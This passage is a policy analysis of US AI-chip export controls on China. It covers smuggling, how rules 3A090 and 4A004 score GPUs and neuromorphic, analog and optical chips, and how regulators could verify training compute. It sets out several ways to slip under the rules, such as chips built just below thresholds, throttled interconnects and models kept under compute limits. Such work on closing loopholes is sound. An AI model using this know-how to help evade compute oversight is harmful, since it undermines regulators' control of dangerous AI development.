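*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), estimates that the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. The lower figure is based on the performance of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips at 8-bit precision, and the higher one on their performance at 4-bit precision, which Huawei's chips and NVIDIA's older Hopper chips can't use for arithmetic. IFP found no company using 4-bit arithmetic to train large models at full speed, so the lower figure was the safer guide to training.

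Both figures assume that China imports no American AI chips, legally or illegally, and that the United States and its allies maintain and strengthen their controls on chipmaking equipment. IFP calculated that unlimited sales of the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, would cut the lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Within days of the report, the Trump administration announced that it would allow H200 sales, so the scenario behind the headline figure no longer matched American policy.

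McGuire and IFP both oppose selling the H200 to China, but their main finding doesn't depend on precise numbers. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as in McGuire's high case, it would produce only a tenth as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2025. However, their estimates cover only the computing power each side produces or buys legally, so they leave out the smuggled or rented chips that Chinese companies have also used.

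### Smuggling and rented chips

A large lead is very sensitive to leaks. Suppose the United States has R times as much new computing power as China, and a fraction s of the American share ends up in China. The lead becomes:

R(1 − s) / (1 + R × s)

If 1% of American chips leak to China, a 21-to-1 American lead falls to 17 to 1, and a 49-to-1 lead falls to 33 to 1. If 5% leak, the leads fall to about 10 to 1 and 13 to 1. With a 5% leak, American developers would hardly notice the missing chips, but China's supply would double in the first case and more than triple in the second.

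*5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper on tracking chips, describes two smuggling prosecutions in California. In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people with shipping NVIDIA processors to China through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a server company after an indictment alleged that more than $300 million of equipment had taken a similar route under false paperwork. The paper also cites an estimate that $1 billion of NVIDIA processors reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. At $28,000 each, $1 billion would buy about 36,000 H100s, enough for the run of 10^26 operations described above, although smugglers charge more and some of the money would pay for servers.

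In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give a much larger total. Their consultancy, SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted NVIDIA chips ended up in China. If all of these were H100s, which use about 1,200 watts each including servers and networking, that would be about 1.25 million chips. Huawei's 2025 output in McGuire's median case is equivalent to 240,000 H100s. The comparison is rough because SemiAnalysis's estimate may cover several years and include newer chips. But if the true total is even half that estimate, smuggling has given China more computing power than a year of Huawei's production.

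Chinese companies have also rented chips legally in other countries. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites an analyst's estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30% of their AI computing power, which adds over 40% to what they have at home. BIS had noticed by 2023 that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad, but it did not restrict most of this access until November 2026. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) connects the new rule with concern about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China.

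Despite these leaks, the controls seem to have made computing power scarce in China, though much less scarce than the production figures imply. Tencent's president said that reduced access to computing power could delay a future model, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data centre plans. In Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, industry insiders say that China has built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, but that these are far from enough for training.

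### Algorithmic progress

Better training methods weaken hardware controls even if no chip leaks. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. This range is wider than the one given earlier for 2025, and its upper end is well above most estimates.

The difference matters a great deal for how long a control would work. One H100 running for a year at 40% utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would be within reach of that single chip once algorithms had improved about 8,000-fold:

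| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 8.2 |
| 10 times | 3.9 |
| 60 times | 2.2 |

This calculation assumes that the improvement continues and that one chip has enough memory, so it is an illustration, not a forecast. A chip that used a tenth of the power at the same speed wouldn't shorten any of these times, but a chip ten times as fast would save about two years at the slowest rate of improvement and half a year at the fastest.

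Sastry and colleagues argue that the effectiveness of chip controls depends on whether governments care about absolute or relative capability. Controls could keep a rival behind for as long as larger training runs produce better results, but they can only delay the spread of a particular dangerous capability.

### Lost sales

American companies lose customers because of export controls. McGuire says NVIDIA earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. Some of that money would have paid for research, and BIS itself cites a 2018 law stating that American security depends on leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. A member of Congress forwarded to BIS a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put only American companies at a disadvantage.

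IFP answers that NVIDIA may lose few sales overall. When high-bandwidth memory and factory capacity are scarce, each Hopper chip for China uses resources that could have gone into a Blackwell chip for an American or allied customer. IFP also argues that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American exports would add to China's supply rather than replace Huawei's chips. Both replies depend on the shortage. If demand elsewhere fell and NVIDIA had chips it couldn't sell, the lost Chinese revenue would be a real cost.

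Smaller companies are less able to afford compliance. Commenters told BIS that its 2022 rule was so complicated that small firms might turn down orders that were legal, to be safe. BIS disagreed that only a few experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the text. Neuromorphic companies would be especially vulnerable because their market is still tiny. Such a company might lose its best customer over a licence requirement that NVIDIA could treat as a routine expense. The security benefit would be small as long as the company's chips can't train large models.

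### Pressure on China to build its own chips

Critics also argue that the controls backfire by pushing China to replace American technology, and there is some evidence for this. Hindustan Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that DeepSeek has been training its next main model, V5, on Huawei chips. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes an analyst who expects a long halt in H200 shipments to speed up China's move to domestic chips. It also reports that open-source software already supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Huawei processors.

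IFP doubts that selling more chips would change China's plans. The Chinese government already restricts foreign chips in critical infrastructure and subsidises its own manufacturers, and IFP expects both to continue whatever the United States does. Sastry and colleagues mention a similar argument, that China was seeking independence long before October 2022. But losing access to foreign chips can make an existing policy more urgent. A laboratory that can buy NVIDIA's chips has little reason to struggle with Huawei's software, and IFP acknowledges that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei hardware after the government made it try using that hardware.

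How quickly China can catch up depends more on chipmaking equipment than on demand. One of the analysts in Global Times names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck and expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for quite some time. McGuire holds a similar view, though the two disagree about almost everything else. If the equipment controls hold, chip restrictions will probably set China back more over the next few years than the added motivation helps it. But if China learns to make better chips without foreign equipment, the controls will have helped create a competitor that American rules can't restrict.

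Chinese developers are short of advanced chips and memory, not electricity, so the pressure doesn't particularly favour low-power designs. A design like NorthPole would appeal to them mainly because they could make it on older production lines.

### National advantage and preventing misuse

Much of the disagreement about these controls comes from two different aims. McGuire describes the goal of the American restrictions as the largest possible advantage over China. IFP lists what the United States would gain from that advantage, including more leading models, stronger cloud companies and faster AI research. On this view, the controls succeed if the United States stays ahead, even if both countries develop dangerous capabilities.

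Barnett wants governments to be able to stop anyone, including American companies, from developing catastrophically dangerous AI. He describes an international agreement that would ban training runs above a certain size and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. Governments would track new chips from the factory, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let other countries verify their compliance. The United States would have to accept the same limits as China, so it might lose the lead that McGuire and IFP want to protect.

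| Measure | Effect on the American lead | Effect on misuse by anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Denying advanced chips to China | Strong if smuggling and renting stay small | Limits Chinese developers, but not American ones or people who download a model |
| Checking everyone who rents large amounts of compute | Small, unless the checks exclude Chinese customers | Could reveal dangerous projects in any country that takes part |
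| An international limit on training runs | May reduce it | Could prevent new dangerous models, but not contain existing ones |
| Controlling small, efficient inference chips | Small | Might hinder some drones and sensors, but would be very hard to enforce |

The two aims sometimes support each other. A concentrated supply chain helps a government exclude a rival, and would also help inspectors count every new chip. The aims conflict when an export ban makes chips harder to track. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, which would make them hard to locate for a later agreement. A separate Chinese supply chain would cause a similar problem, because China would have to open its factories to inspection voluntarily.

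The United States has also begun to control models directly. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government required a licence for any export of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere in the world. Unlike an export control on hardware, this requirement covers people who would never need to buy a chip. But it depends on nationality, so a hospital in an allied country would need a licence and an American criminal would not.

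## How export rules measure a chip, and which efficient designs they miss

The US export control list has covered brain-inspired computers by name since at least 2001. In that year's *Category 4*, the list's computer chapter, entry 4A004 covered "neural computers", "optical computers" and "systolic array computers", with no minimum speed. The entry for ordinary digital computers, 4A003, had a limit of 6,500 million theoretical operations per second. Intel's Loihi 2, a small research chip, is rated at about 5,000 times that speed.

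### Brain-inspired and optical computers in entry 4A004

Entry 4A004 still lists the same three kinds of computer in the August 2026 text of *The Commerce Control List* on eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules. Meanwhile, officials have raised the limit for digital computers to 70 trillion weighted operations per second. That is roughly 10,000 times the old limit, though the two limits use different units.

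To meet the legal definition of a neural computer, a device must be designed or modified to mimic a neuron or a group of neurons. It must also be distinguished by its "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" based on previous data, which means the hardware itself has to learn.

A GPU falls outside this definition because software does the learning and the chip only performs the arithmetic. IBM's NorthPole probably falls outside it too, because it only runs trained networks. Intel's Loihi 2 fits much better, because its circuits can adjust the weights as pulses pass through. The entry names no products, so an exporter has to classify its own chip or ask BIS for a ruling. If the aim is to control powerful AI, the definition is odd, because it may cover a small chip that learns to recognise gestures but doesn't cover a data centre full of H100s.

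The definition of an optical computer is also narrow. The machine must use light to represent data, and its logic must consist of "directly coupled optical devices". Many optical AI chips convert the signal back to electronic form after each layer of the network, so they may not qualify. To count as a systolic array computer, a machine must let the user control the flow of data at the level of individual logic gates. Engineers call the grid of multipliers in Google's TPU a systolic array, but its users don't have that control.

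A second entry, 3A001.a.9, used to cover the chips themselves. *Category 3*, a 2009 copy of the electronics chapter, lists it as "neural network integrated circuits", again with no minimum speed. That item number is now empty, but entry 4A004 also covers components "specially designed" for a neural computer, so a neuromorphic chip sold separately might still fall under it. An exception allows shipments worth up to $5,000 to eligible countries without a licence, which could cover a single research board.

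Other parts of 3A001 can apply to a neuromorphic chip for reasons unrelated to AI. One item covers chips that can withstand a radiation dose of 5,000 grays or more, and another covers processors rated for the full range from −55 to +125 °C. A space-grade chip containing BrainChip's Akida processor could reach the radiation threshold even though it computes slowly. Separate entries cover electronics specially designed for military use. These rules may do more to control a neuromorphic chip for a missile than any rule based on its speed.

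### How 3A090 measures speed

Most of the debate about AI chips concerns 3A090, the entry BIS created in October 2022. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The factor of 2 is there because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied.

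To calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP), the exporter adds up the theoretical peak speeds of all its processing units. If the chip handles several number formats, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP. Speeds that depend on skipping zeros don't count if the chip can also do dense processing, which means performing every multiplication. For most chips, TPP is therefore the advertised dense speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format.

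Without sparsity, the H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

At 16 bits, the H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second, which gives the same score. Multiplying by the bit length stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's score by switching to a longer format that runs at half the speed. It also means that splitting each 16-bit operation into two 8-bit ones doesn't raise the score.

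The other measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area

The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies with non-planar transistors. These transistors rise above the silicon surface, and manufacturers use them in more advanced processes. A company therefore can't reduce the density by adding a large, cheap die from an older production line. But a chip made entirely on such a line has an applicable area of zero, so the formula can't be used to calculate its density.

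The entry combines the two measures in four ways:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The entry also includes a test of purpose. If the maker neither designed nor marketed a chip for data centres, the entry applies only at a TPP of 4,800 or more. A robot chip with a TPP of 4,700 is therefore exempt at any density, but would lose the exemption if its maker started advertising it for data centres. Nearly all neuromorphic chips on sale are for sensors and other small devices, so this test alone would exempt them.

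These thresholds come from the August 2026 text. A rule that took effect on 19 November changed who needs a licence for 3A090 chips and removed two licence exceptions, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It also set a limit of 12 million TPP on the computing power that a data centre with controlled chips can provide to certain foreign companies without a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 750 H100s, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports.

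### Why BIS changed the test in 2023

The original version of 3A090 covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). The condition made sense because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly when they train a large model. But a manufacturer could avoid the rule by slowing the connection while keeping the arithmetic just as fast, as NVIDIA did with the A800 and H800, which it made for Chinese customers.

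The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the condition in October 2023. In the notice quoted by Export Compliance Daily, it said it did so because chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training. BIS also simplified the calculations.

Performance density closes a loophole that a limit on speed alone would leave open. Suppose a company makes a 300-square-millimetre data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,700. It would be just below the 4,800 limit, and three of them would nearly match an H100. But its performance density is 15.7, so paragraph a.2 covers it.

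The new thresholds also let manufacturers design chips that fall just below them. NVIDIA's H20, another chip for China, does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density about 2.9, just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. In April 2025 the US government nevertheless told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. BIS can therefore restrict a chip that falls below the published limits, but other manufacturers can't predict when it will do so.

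### NorthPole and Loihi 2 under the test

IBM rates a NorthPole card at about 399 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Multiplying that figure, in trillions, by 4 bits gives a TPP of 1,597, just below the lowest threshold of 1,600. Given how many operations its cores do per clock cycle, the chip would reach the threshold with a slightly faster clock, at about 381 megahertz.

Even a TPP slightly above 1,600 wouldn't bring NorthPole under the controls. Its die is about 800 square millimetres, so its density is only 2.0, and the lowest density limit for a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is 3.2. This table treats every chip as a data-centre product, which is the strictest case.

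| Chip | Dense speed, trillion operations per second | TPP | Die area, square millimetres | Performance density | Thresholds met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | a.1 and a.2 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 296 at 8 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | None |
| IBM NorthPole | 399 at 4 bits | 1,600 | 800 | 2.0 | None |
| Intel Loihi 2 | 33.9 at 8 bits | 271 | 31 | 8.7 | None |

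A NorthPole chip of the same size that ran 50% faster would have a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 3.0, so paragraph b.1 would cover it. IBM could probably make such a chip by moving to a newer manufacturing process. NorthPole falls outside the rule mainly because it is made with an old process, not because its design is brain-inspired.

Loihi 2 has a high density but a very low speed. If Intel put six of the dies in one package and sold it for data centres, the package would have a TPP of about 1,630 and would meet a.2. Connecting separate chips on circuit boards doesn't have this effect, because entry 4A090, which covers computers, applies only if at least one chip inside meets the limits in 3A090. Hala Point, Intel's machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, has a combined TPP of about 312,000, equivalent to 20 H100s, but none of its chips comes close to the limit. The older entry 4A004 may still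 cover it as a neural computer.

Chips that fall outside 3A090 can still be controlled. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* describes a lower category, 3A991.p, for chips that do at least 8 trillion operations per second or move at least 150 gigabytes per second. The operations threshold doesn't adjust for bit length, so NorthPole and Loihi 2 both exceed it easily. But exporters need a licence for 3A991.p chips in far fewer cases than for 3A090 chips.

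### Analog and optical chips

Entry 3A090 covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that meet the thresholds. Read literally, this excludes a chip that computes only with analog signals. But most analog AI chips also have digital circuits, which control the chip and apply the fixed function after each layer. Such a chip has a digital processing unit, but the unit does only a small part of the arithmetic. It is unclear whether the exporter must also count the analog part.

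The difference could be very large. Imagine an analog grid with a thousand rows and a thousand columns that processes a new set of inputs 100 million times a second. It does 100 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second. If its inputs have 8 bits, then:

TPP = 2 × 100 × 8 = 1,600

If only the digital circuits count, the TPP could be close to zero. The bit length is also uncertain, because an electrical resistance that drifts over time doesn't have an exact number of bits. An exporter could use the precision of the converters that feed signals into the grid as the bit length. With 4-bit converters, the TPP would fall to 800.

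The rules give some support for counting the analog part. The formula adds up "all processing units", not only digital ones. The notes to 3A090 list neural processors and in-memory processors among the chips it covers, and 4A090 counts analog computers as computers. But an in-memory processor can be digital, and 4A090 depends on the limits in 3A090, so neither note settles the question. A cautious exporter would count the whole grid.

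The list treats optical integrated circuits as integrated circuits, so using light doesn't by itself put a chip outside 3A090. The question is again whether multiplication by light belongs to a digital processing unit. Another item, 3A001.a.6, covers optical chips for signal processing if they contain a laser, a light detector and waveguides, so it would not cover a chip that receives its light from a separate laser.

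### Spikes and skipped operations

When a pulse arrives, the simplest spiking chips just add a weight. One could describe this as multiplying the weight by 1 or 0 and adding the result, which is a multiply-accumulate operation. With 8-bit weights, the bit length would be 8. But the circuit never multiplies, so a manufacturer could argue that its TPP is zero.

That argument is weaker for Loihi 2, whose pulses can carry numbers of up to 32 bits that the chip multiplies by the weights. Even if every operation counted as 32-bit, Loihi 2's TPP would be only about 1,085, so the dispute doesn't affect its status, though it could affect that of a much larger spiking chip.

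Even an agreed way of counting additions would not show how much useful work the chip does. With T time steps and a pulse in a fraction r of them, r × T additions replace one multiplication, so the TPP of a conventional chip that could do the same work is roughly:

equivalent TPP ≈ TPP of the spiking chip / (r × T)

A spiking chip with a TPP of 1,500 does the work of a conventional chip with a TPP of 500 if it needs 15 time steps and a fifth of the positions have a pulse. If it needed only one time step and a tenth of the positions had a pulse, it could do the work of a chip with a TPP of 15,000, nearly as much as an H100, while its own TPP stayed below every threshold. No current spiking chip does this for a large language model. In SpikingBrain2.0, about 36% of the positions have a pulse, so the advantage would disappear by the third time step.

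Conventional chips that skip zeros have a similar advantage, because the rule uses their dense speed. Using dense speed is generally reasonable, since the benefit of skipping depends on the network, and a manufacturer could advertise almost any speed by choosing a network with enough zeros. But as developers get better at building sparse networks, TPP will understate the performance of chips designed for them.

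### Memory and low precision

A larger gap in the current rule is memory speed, which TPP doesn't include even though it often limits inference more than arithmetic does.

NorthPole has about a tenth of the H100's TPP. But in IBM's 2024 test, each NorthPole card produced 53% as many tokens per second as an H100 serving 16 users, partly because NorthPole's memory is faster. Output per card was much lower with a larger model.

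BIS controls fast memory as a separate product. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory that supplies more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre. By the same calculation, NorthPole's memory supplies about 16, eight times the limit. But the paragraph is meant for separate memory products, and NorthPole's memory is part of the processor. There is a similar gap for the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but slightly faster memory, so its TPP greatly understates its inference performance.

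Low-precision arithmetic also lowers a chip's score. A chip that does 600 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 9,600, while one that does the same number of 4-bit operations has a TPP of 2,400. If a developer can convert a model to 4 bits without noticeably worsening it, both chips can do the same amount of useful work. This matters mainly for inference.

### Comparing the two approaches

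| Design | 4A004, by type of computer | 3A090, by performance |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Not covered | Covered |
| Intel Loihi 2 | Probably covered | Not covered |
| IBM NorthPole | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Analog chip that only runs trained networks | Probably not covered | Depends on whether analog operations count |
| Optical chip with electronic steps between layers | Probably not covered | Depends on whether optical operations count |

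Officials can easily write a rule that names a type of computer before anyone knows how fast the technology will become. In 2001 they could cover neural computers without predicting the speed of Loihi 2. But the entry has kept the same three categories for 25 years, while AI developers made most of their progress with GPUs. It also has no minimum performance threshold, so it can restrict a harmless laboratory device.

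A performance threshold goes out of date as well, because chips get faster. The 2001 limit for digital computers would now cover an ordinary phone. Officials can fix this by changing a number, and in the meantime the rule covers any conventional design that is fast enough, whatever its maker calls it. This is a strong reason to prefer performance measures for data-centre chips. However, these measures depend on a way of counting, and designers can improve whatever the count leaves out.

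BIS also uses a cruder physical measure. Under the August text, a foundry must presume that a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is a controlled data-centre chip. An approved or authorised designer can overcome the presumption by certifying the chip's TPP and density. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can show that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This limit rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) reports that the November rule narrowed the options for chips from other designers.

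Counting transistors doesn't require defining an operation, so it works for spiking chips as well as GPUs. It also works well for designs that keep their memory beside the arithmetic, because on-chip memory usually needs six transistors per bit. About 625 megabytes of it would be enough to reach the limit of 30 billion transistors. NorthPole, with 22 billion in total, is below that limit, but a successor with four times the memory would be well above it. However, a transistor count is a poor guide to speed, and a control based on it alone would flag a large, slow memory chip as dangerous. The count is better suited to deciding which chips need a closer look, which is how BIS uses it.

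### Should the test include energy?

3A090 does not measure energy use. If an engineer cut the H100's power from 700 watts to 70 without changing its speed or size, its classification would stay the same. The best argument for adding an energy measure is that such a chip would let a developer do far more computation at a site with limited power, and make the site harder to detect.

The simplest one would be TPP per watt:

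| Chip | TPP | Power, watts | TPP per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,800 | 700 | 23 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 1,000 | 36 |
| Google TPU v7 | 36,900 | 600 | 62 |
| IBM NorthPole | 1,600 | 42–55 | 29–38 |
| Intel Loihi 2 | 271 | 2.26 | 120 |

A limit of 25 TPP per watt would cover Loihi 2, which can't hold a large language model, and leave out the H100, so efficiency alone is the wrong test. BIS could combine it with a minimum TPP, as it already does with performance density. A rule covering data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 25 TPP per watt would exempt Loihi 2. But the B200 and Google's TPU already exceed the existing TPP limit of 4,800, so NorthPole is the only chip in the table that could be newly covered. A Chinese company could probably make a similar chip on existing production lines, so restricting NorthPole would have little benefit.

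An energy measure would also be easier to manipulate. The energy to switch a transistor rises with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 20% saves about 36% of that energy, although the chip must then run more slowly. A manufacturer could rate its chip at a high voltage, where it is inefficient, and leave the buyer to lower the voltage. Power also varies with the task and the number of users, whereas die area is fixed once the chip leaves the factory.

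The control list contains a few energy limits. Item 3A001.d.1 covers superconducting circuits that use less than 10⁻¹⁴ joules each time a logic gate switches, and another item covers certain atomic clocks that draw less than one watt. The superconducting limit has not changed since at least 2009. By Mead's figures, an ordinary transistor in 1990 used about ten times the limit. An H100 now uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation that involves hundreds of gates, so ordinary silicon gates must be well below it. An energy threshold for AI chips would need regular updates to avoid becoming outdated in the same way.

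An energy measure would also do little about small drones and sensors unless BIS dropped both the minimum TPP and the data-centre test. The rule would then cover household devices too. Controls on military electronics and on particular uses are more precise.

For data-centre chips, BIS would gain more from a limit on memory speed that also counts memory inside the processor. It should also state how to count spikes and analog operations before anyone builds a chip large enough for the answer to matter. A limit on total TPP already works for efficient hardware, because 12 million TPP is the same amount of computing power whether the hardware draws a megawatt or a tenth of one.

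## Oversight of models and data centres when computation needs little power

Export rules are based on how fast a chip can work, while safety laws for AI models are mostly based on the number of operations used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The Act then treats the model as a systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable.

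President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the American threshold ten times higher, requiring developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Cloud providers had to report clusters that could do more than 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster of that speed needs about 100,000 H100s, and at 40% utilisation it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

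Because both thresholds count operations, a developer who switched to chips that used a tenth of the power would have the same duties.

Developers can also stay below a threshold without unusual hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a taxonomy of 20 ways to monitor or restrict computing, describes four methods. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, or train a small model to imitate a large one that it never releases. It can also add parameters to a model after training it below the threshold, or give a finished model more computation for each answer. Efficient chips help most with the last of these. With the same power supply and enough memory, a chip that is ten times as efficient lets a reasoning model do ten times as much computation on each question, and none of it counts as training.

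### Do brain-inspired chips escape compute thresholds?

Kashif and colleagues argue that neuromorphic systems escape three tools regulators rely on: compute thresholds, inspection of fixed weights, and records of training data. They think thresholds fail because a pulse has no simple equivalent in floating-point operations.

Their main evidence is IBM's NorthPole test, which has little to do with these thresholds because NorthPole only runs finished models and the thresholds apply to training. To find out how much compute went into the model in that test, an official would look at the hardware that trained it. The training compute of a large spiking language model such as SpikingBrain is also easy to count, because it was trained on conventional accelerators.

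Counting training operations would become difficult if someone trained a large model directly on spiking chips. Suppose a training run would take 5 × 10^25 operations on GPUs, half of them multiplications and half additions. If the spiking chips did one addition for every ten of those multiplications, they would do 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the EU threshold of 10^25. A developer could claim the total was zero, because adding whole numbers is not a floating-point operation. A regulator could instead count every arithmetic operation, or ask how many operations the same model would have taken on GPUs. The GPU equivalent would be a better guide to the model's capability, but it would depend on the developer's estimate.

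Better algorithms already cause the same problem. The spiking chips in this example reduce the count by a factor of 20. At the slowest rate of progress estimated for 2025, algorithms would achieve the same reduction in under three years.

Compute thresholds were never meant to cover small devices that do useful work with very few operations, which also worry Kashif and colleagues. A network that steers a small drone needs far less than 10^25 operations on any chip. The AI Act regulates most smaller systems according to their use, with stricter duties for riskier uses, so the same duties apply to a medical device whether it contains a GPU or a spiking chip. The Act exempts systems that are only for military purposes, so it would not cover an army drone with either chip.

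### Auditing a system that keeps learning

The AI Act requires technical documentation of how a high-risk system works and records of the data used to train it. Kashif and colleagues point out that these requirements assume the system stops learning before anyone uses it.

For many neuromorphic chips, developers train the network elsewhere and load the finished weights. Loihi 2 can also adjust its weights while it runs, which makes auditing harder. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends in test inputs and studies the outputs. In a white-box audit, the auditor also inspects the weights and the activity inside the network. Both describe the system only as it was at the time of the audit. If a household robot keeps learning from its owner, its behaviour a month later may differ from what the auditor saw, and an identical robot in another home will have learned different things.

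Systems that learn during use are hard to certify, whether or not they use spikes. A GPU system that updates its weights every night would be just as hard to certify as a Loihi 2 chip that learns. A manufacturer could turn learning off on Loihi 2 or save regular copies of the weights. Copying everything in the chip's 25 megabytes of memory every hour would produce 600 megabytes a day, which a robot could easily store. But 10,000 battery-powered sensors would have to send 6 terabytes a day by radio, which could easily take more energy than the chips themselves use.

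Analog chips are harder to audit, even when they don't learn. Two chips loaded with the same network won't behave in exactly the same way, because of drift and variation between devices. An auditor would have to test the actual device, or at least a sample from the production line.

Records of training data raise a privacy problem. A manufacturer can document the data it used to train a device before sale, but it can't document what the device learns from later unless the device stores what it senses. A radar sensor in a bedroom would then have to keep a record of the people in the room, which seems worse than an incomplete audit trail. It would be safer to let only a small part of the network learn, or to reset the device regularly to a version an auditor has tested, but either would give up some of the benefit of learning.

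For networks that change constantly, Kashif and colleagues suggest that auditors study patterns of activity over time, such as how neurons synchronise and which stable states the network settles into. This is a reasonable research idea, but they don't show that any such pattern would reveal dangerous behaviour.

### Energy per inference and weight changes as warning signs

Kashif and colleagues propose two measures that regulators could use in place of operation counts and fixed weights. One is energy per inference, the number of joules a chip uses to produce one output on a standard test. They would require manufacturers to publish it for every chip intended for small devices. It depends on both the model and the chip:

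energy per inference = operations per inference / operations per joule

Low energy use per output can mean that the model is small or that the chip is efficient. Recognising a handwritten digit, for example, takes far less energy on a Loihi 2 chip than on a GPU but is equally harmless on both. A large model that can attack a computer network uses much more energy per output than a digit classifier, and moving it to a more efficient chip does not make it safer. Neither a minimum nor a maximum threshold for energy per output would therefore single out the dangerous systems.

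The measure would be more useful for estimating how much a site can do. At the efficiencies in IBM's test, a megawatt of chip power would produce about 4.8 million tokens per second from H100s serving 16 users each, or 42 million from NorthPole cards. An inspector who assumed the wrong chip would misjudge the site's output by a factor of nearly nine. Kashif and colleagues also suggest building energy limits into the hardware, but a fixed limit would allow more computation as chips became more efficient.

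Their other measure is the share of weights that change in a given period:

weight-change ratio = weights changed in the period / total weights

Many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule updates a connection, so software only has to collect the flags at regular intervals to calculate the share of weights that changed (0.2% if 2,000 of a million changed). A low, steady share suggests that the model is mostly frozen, while a sudden rise could mean that its surroundings have changed or that someone has tampered with it. The operator could then restrict the device without anyone seeing the weights.

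The ratio shows how many weights changed, but not by how much or with what effect. Better lighting in a room might change thousands of weights harmlessly, while an attacker might need to change only a few. A steady 0.2% over 500 periods could mean that the same 2,000 weights keep changing, or that every weight has changed once. Drift in an analog chip wouldn't raise a flag, because no learning rule causes it.

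Any model with fixed weights scores zero on this ratio, however dangerous it is, including GLM-5.2, one of the open-weight models in AISI's cyberattack tests. The ratio is more useful for helping an auditor judge when old test results may no longer apply. For that purpose, the device should also log how much its weights have changed since the last test, and the owner must not be able to switch off the log.

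### What power, heat and satellite images can show

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report. Electricity is an obvious place to start, because large sites already have meters. An inspector could estimate the compute as follows:

compute ≈ metered energy × share reaching the chips × operations per joule × utilisation

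The estimate depends directly on the chips' efficiency. This table shows the power a whole site would need, assuming the same utilisation and overheads as in earlier examples.

| Training run | H100-class site, megawatts | Site ten times as efficient, megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations in 90 days | 5.5 | 0.55 |
| 10^25 operations in a year | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 10^26 operations in 90 days | 55 | 5.5 |
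| 10^26 operations in a year | 14 | 1.4 |

A site that draws 5.5 megawatts for 90 days could have done 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The power meter alone can't show which, so an inspector also needs to know what chips are inside.

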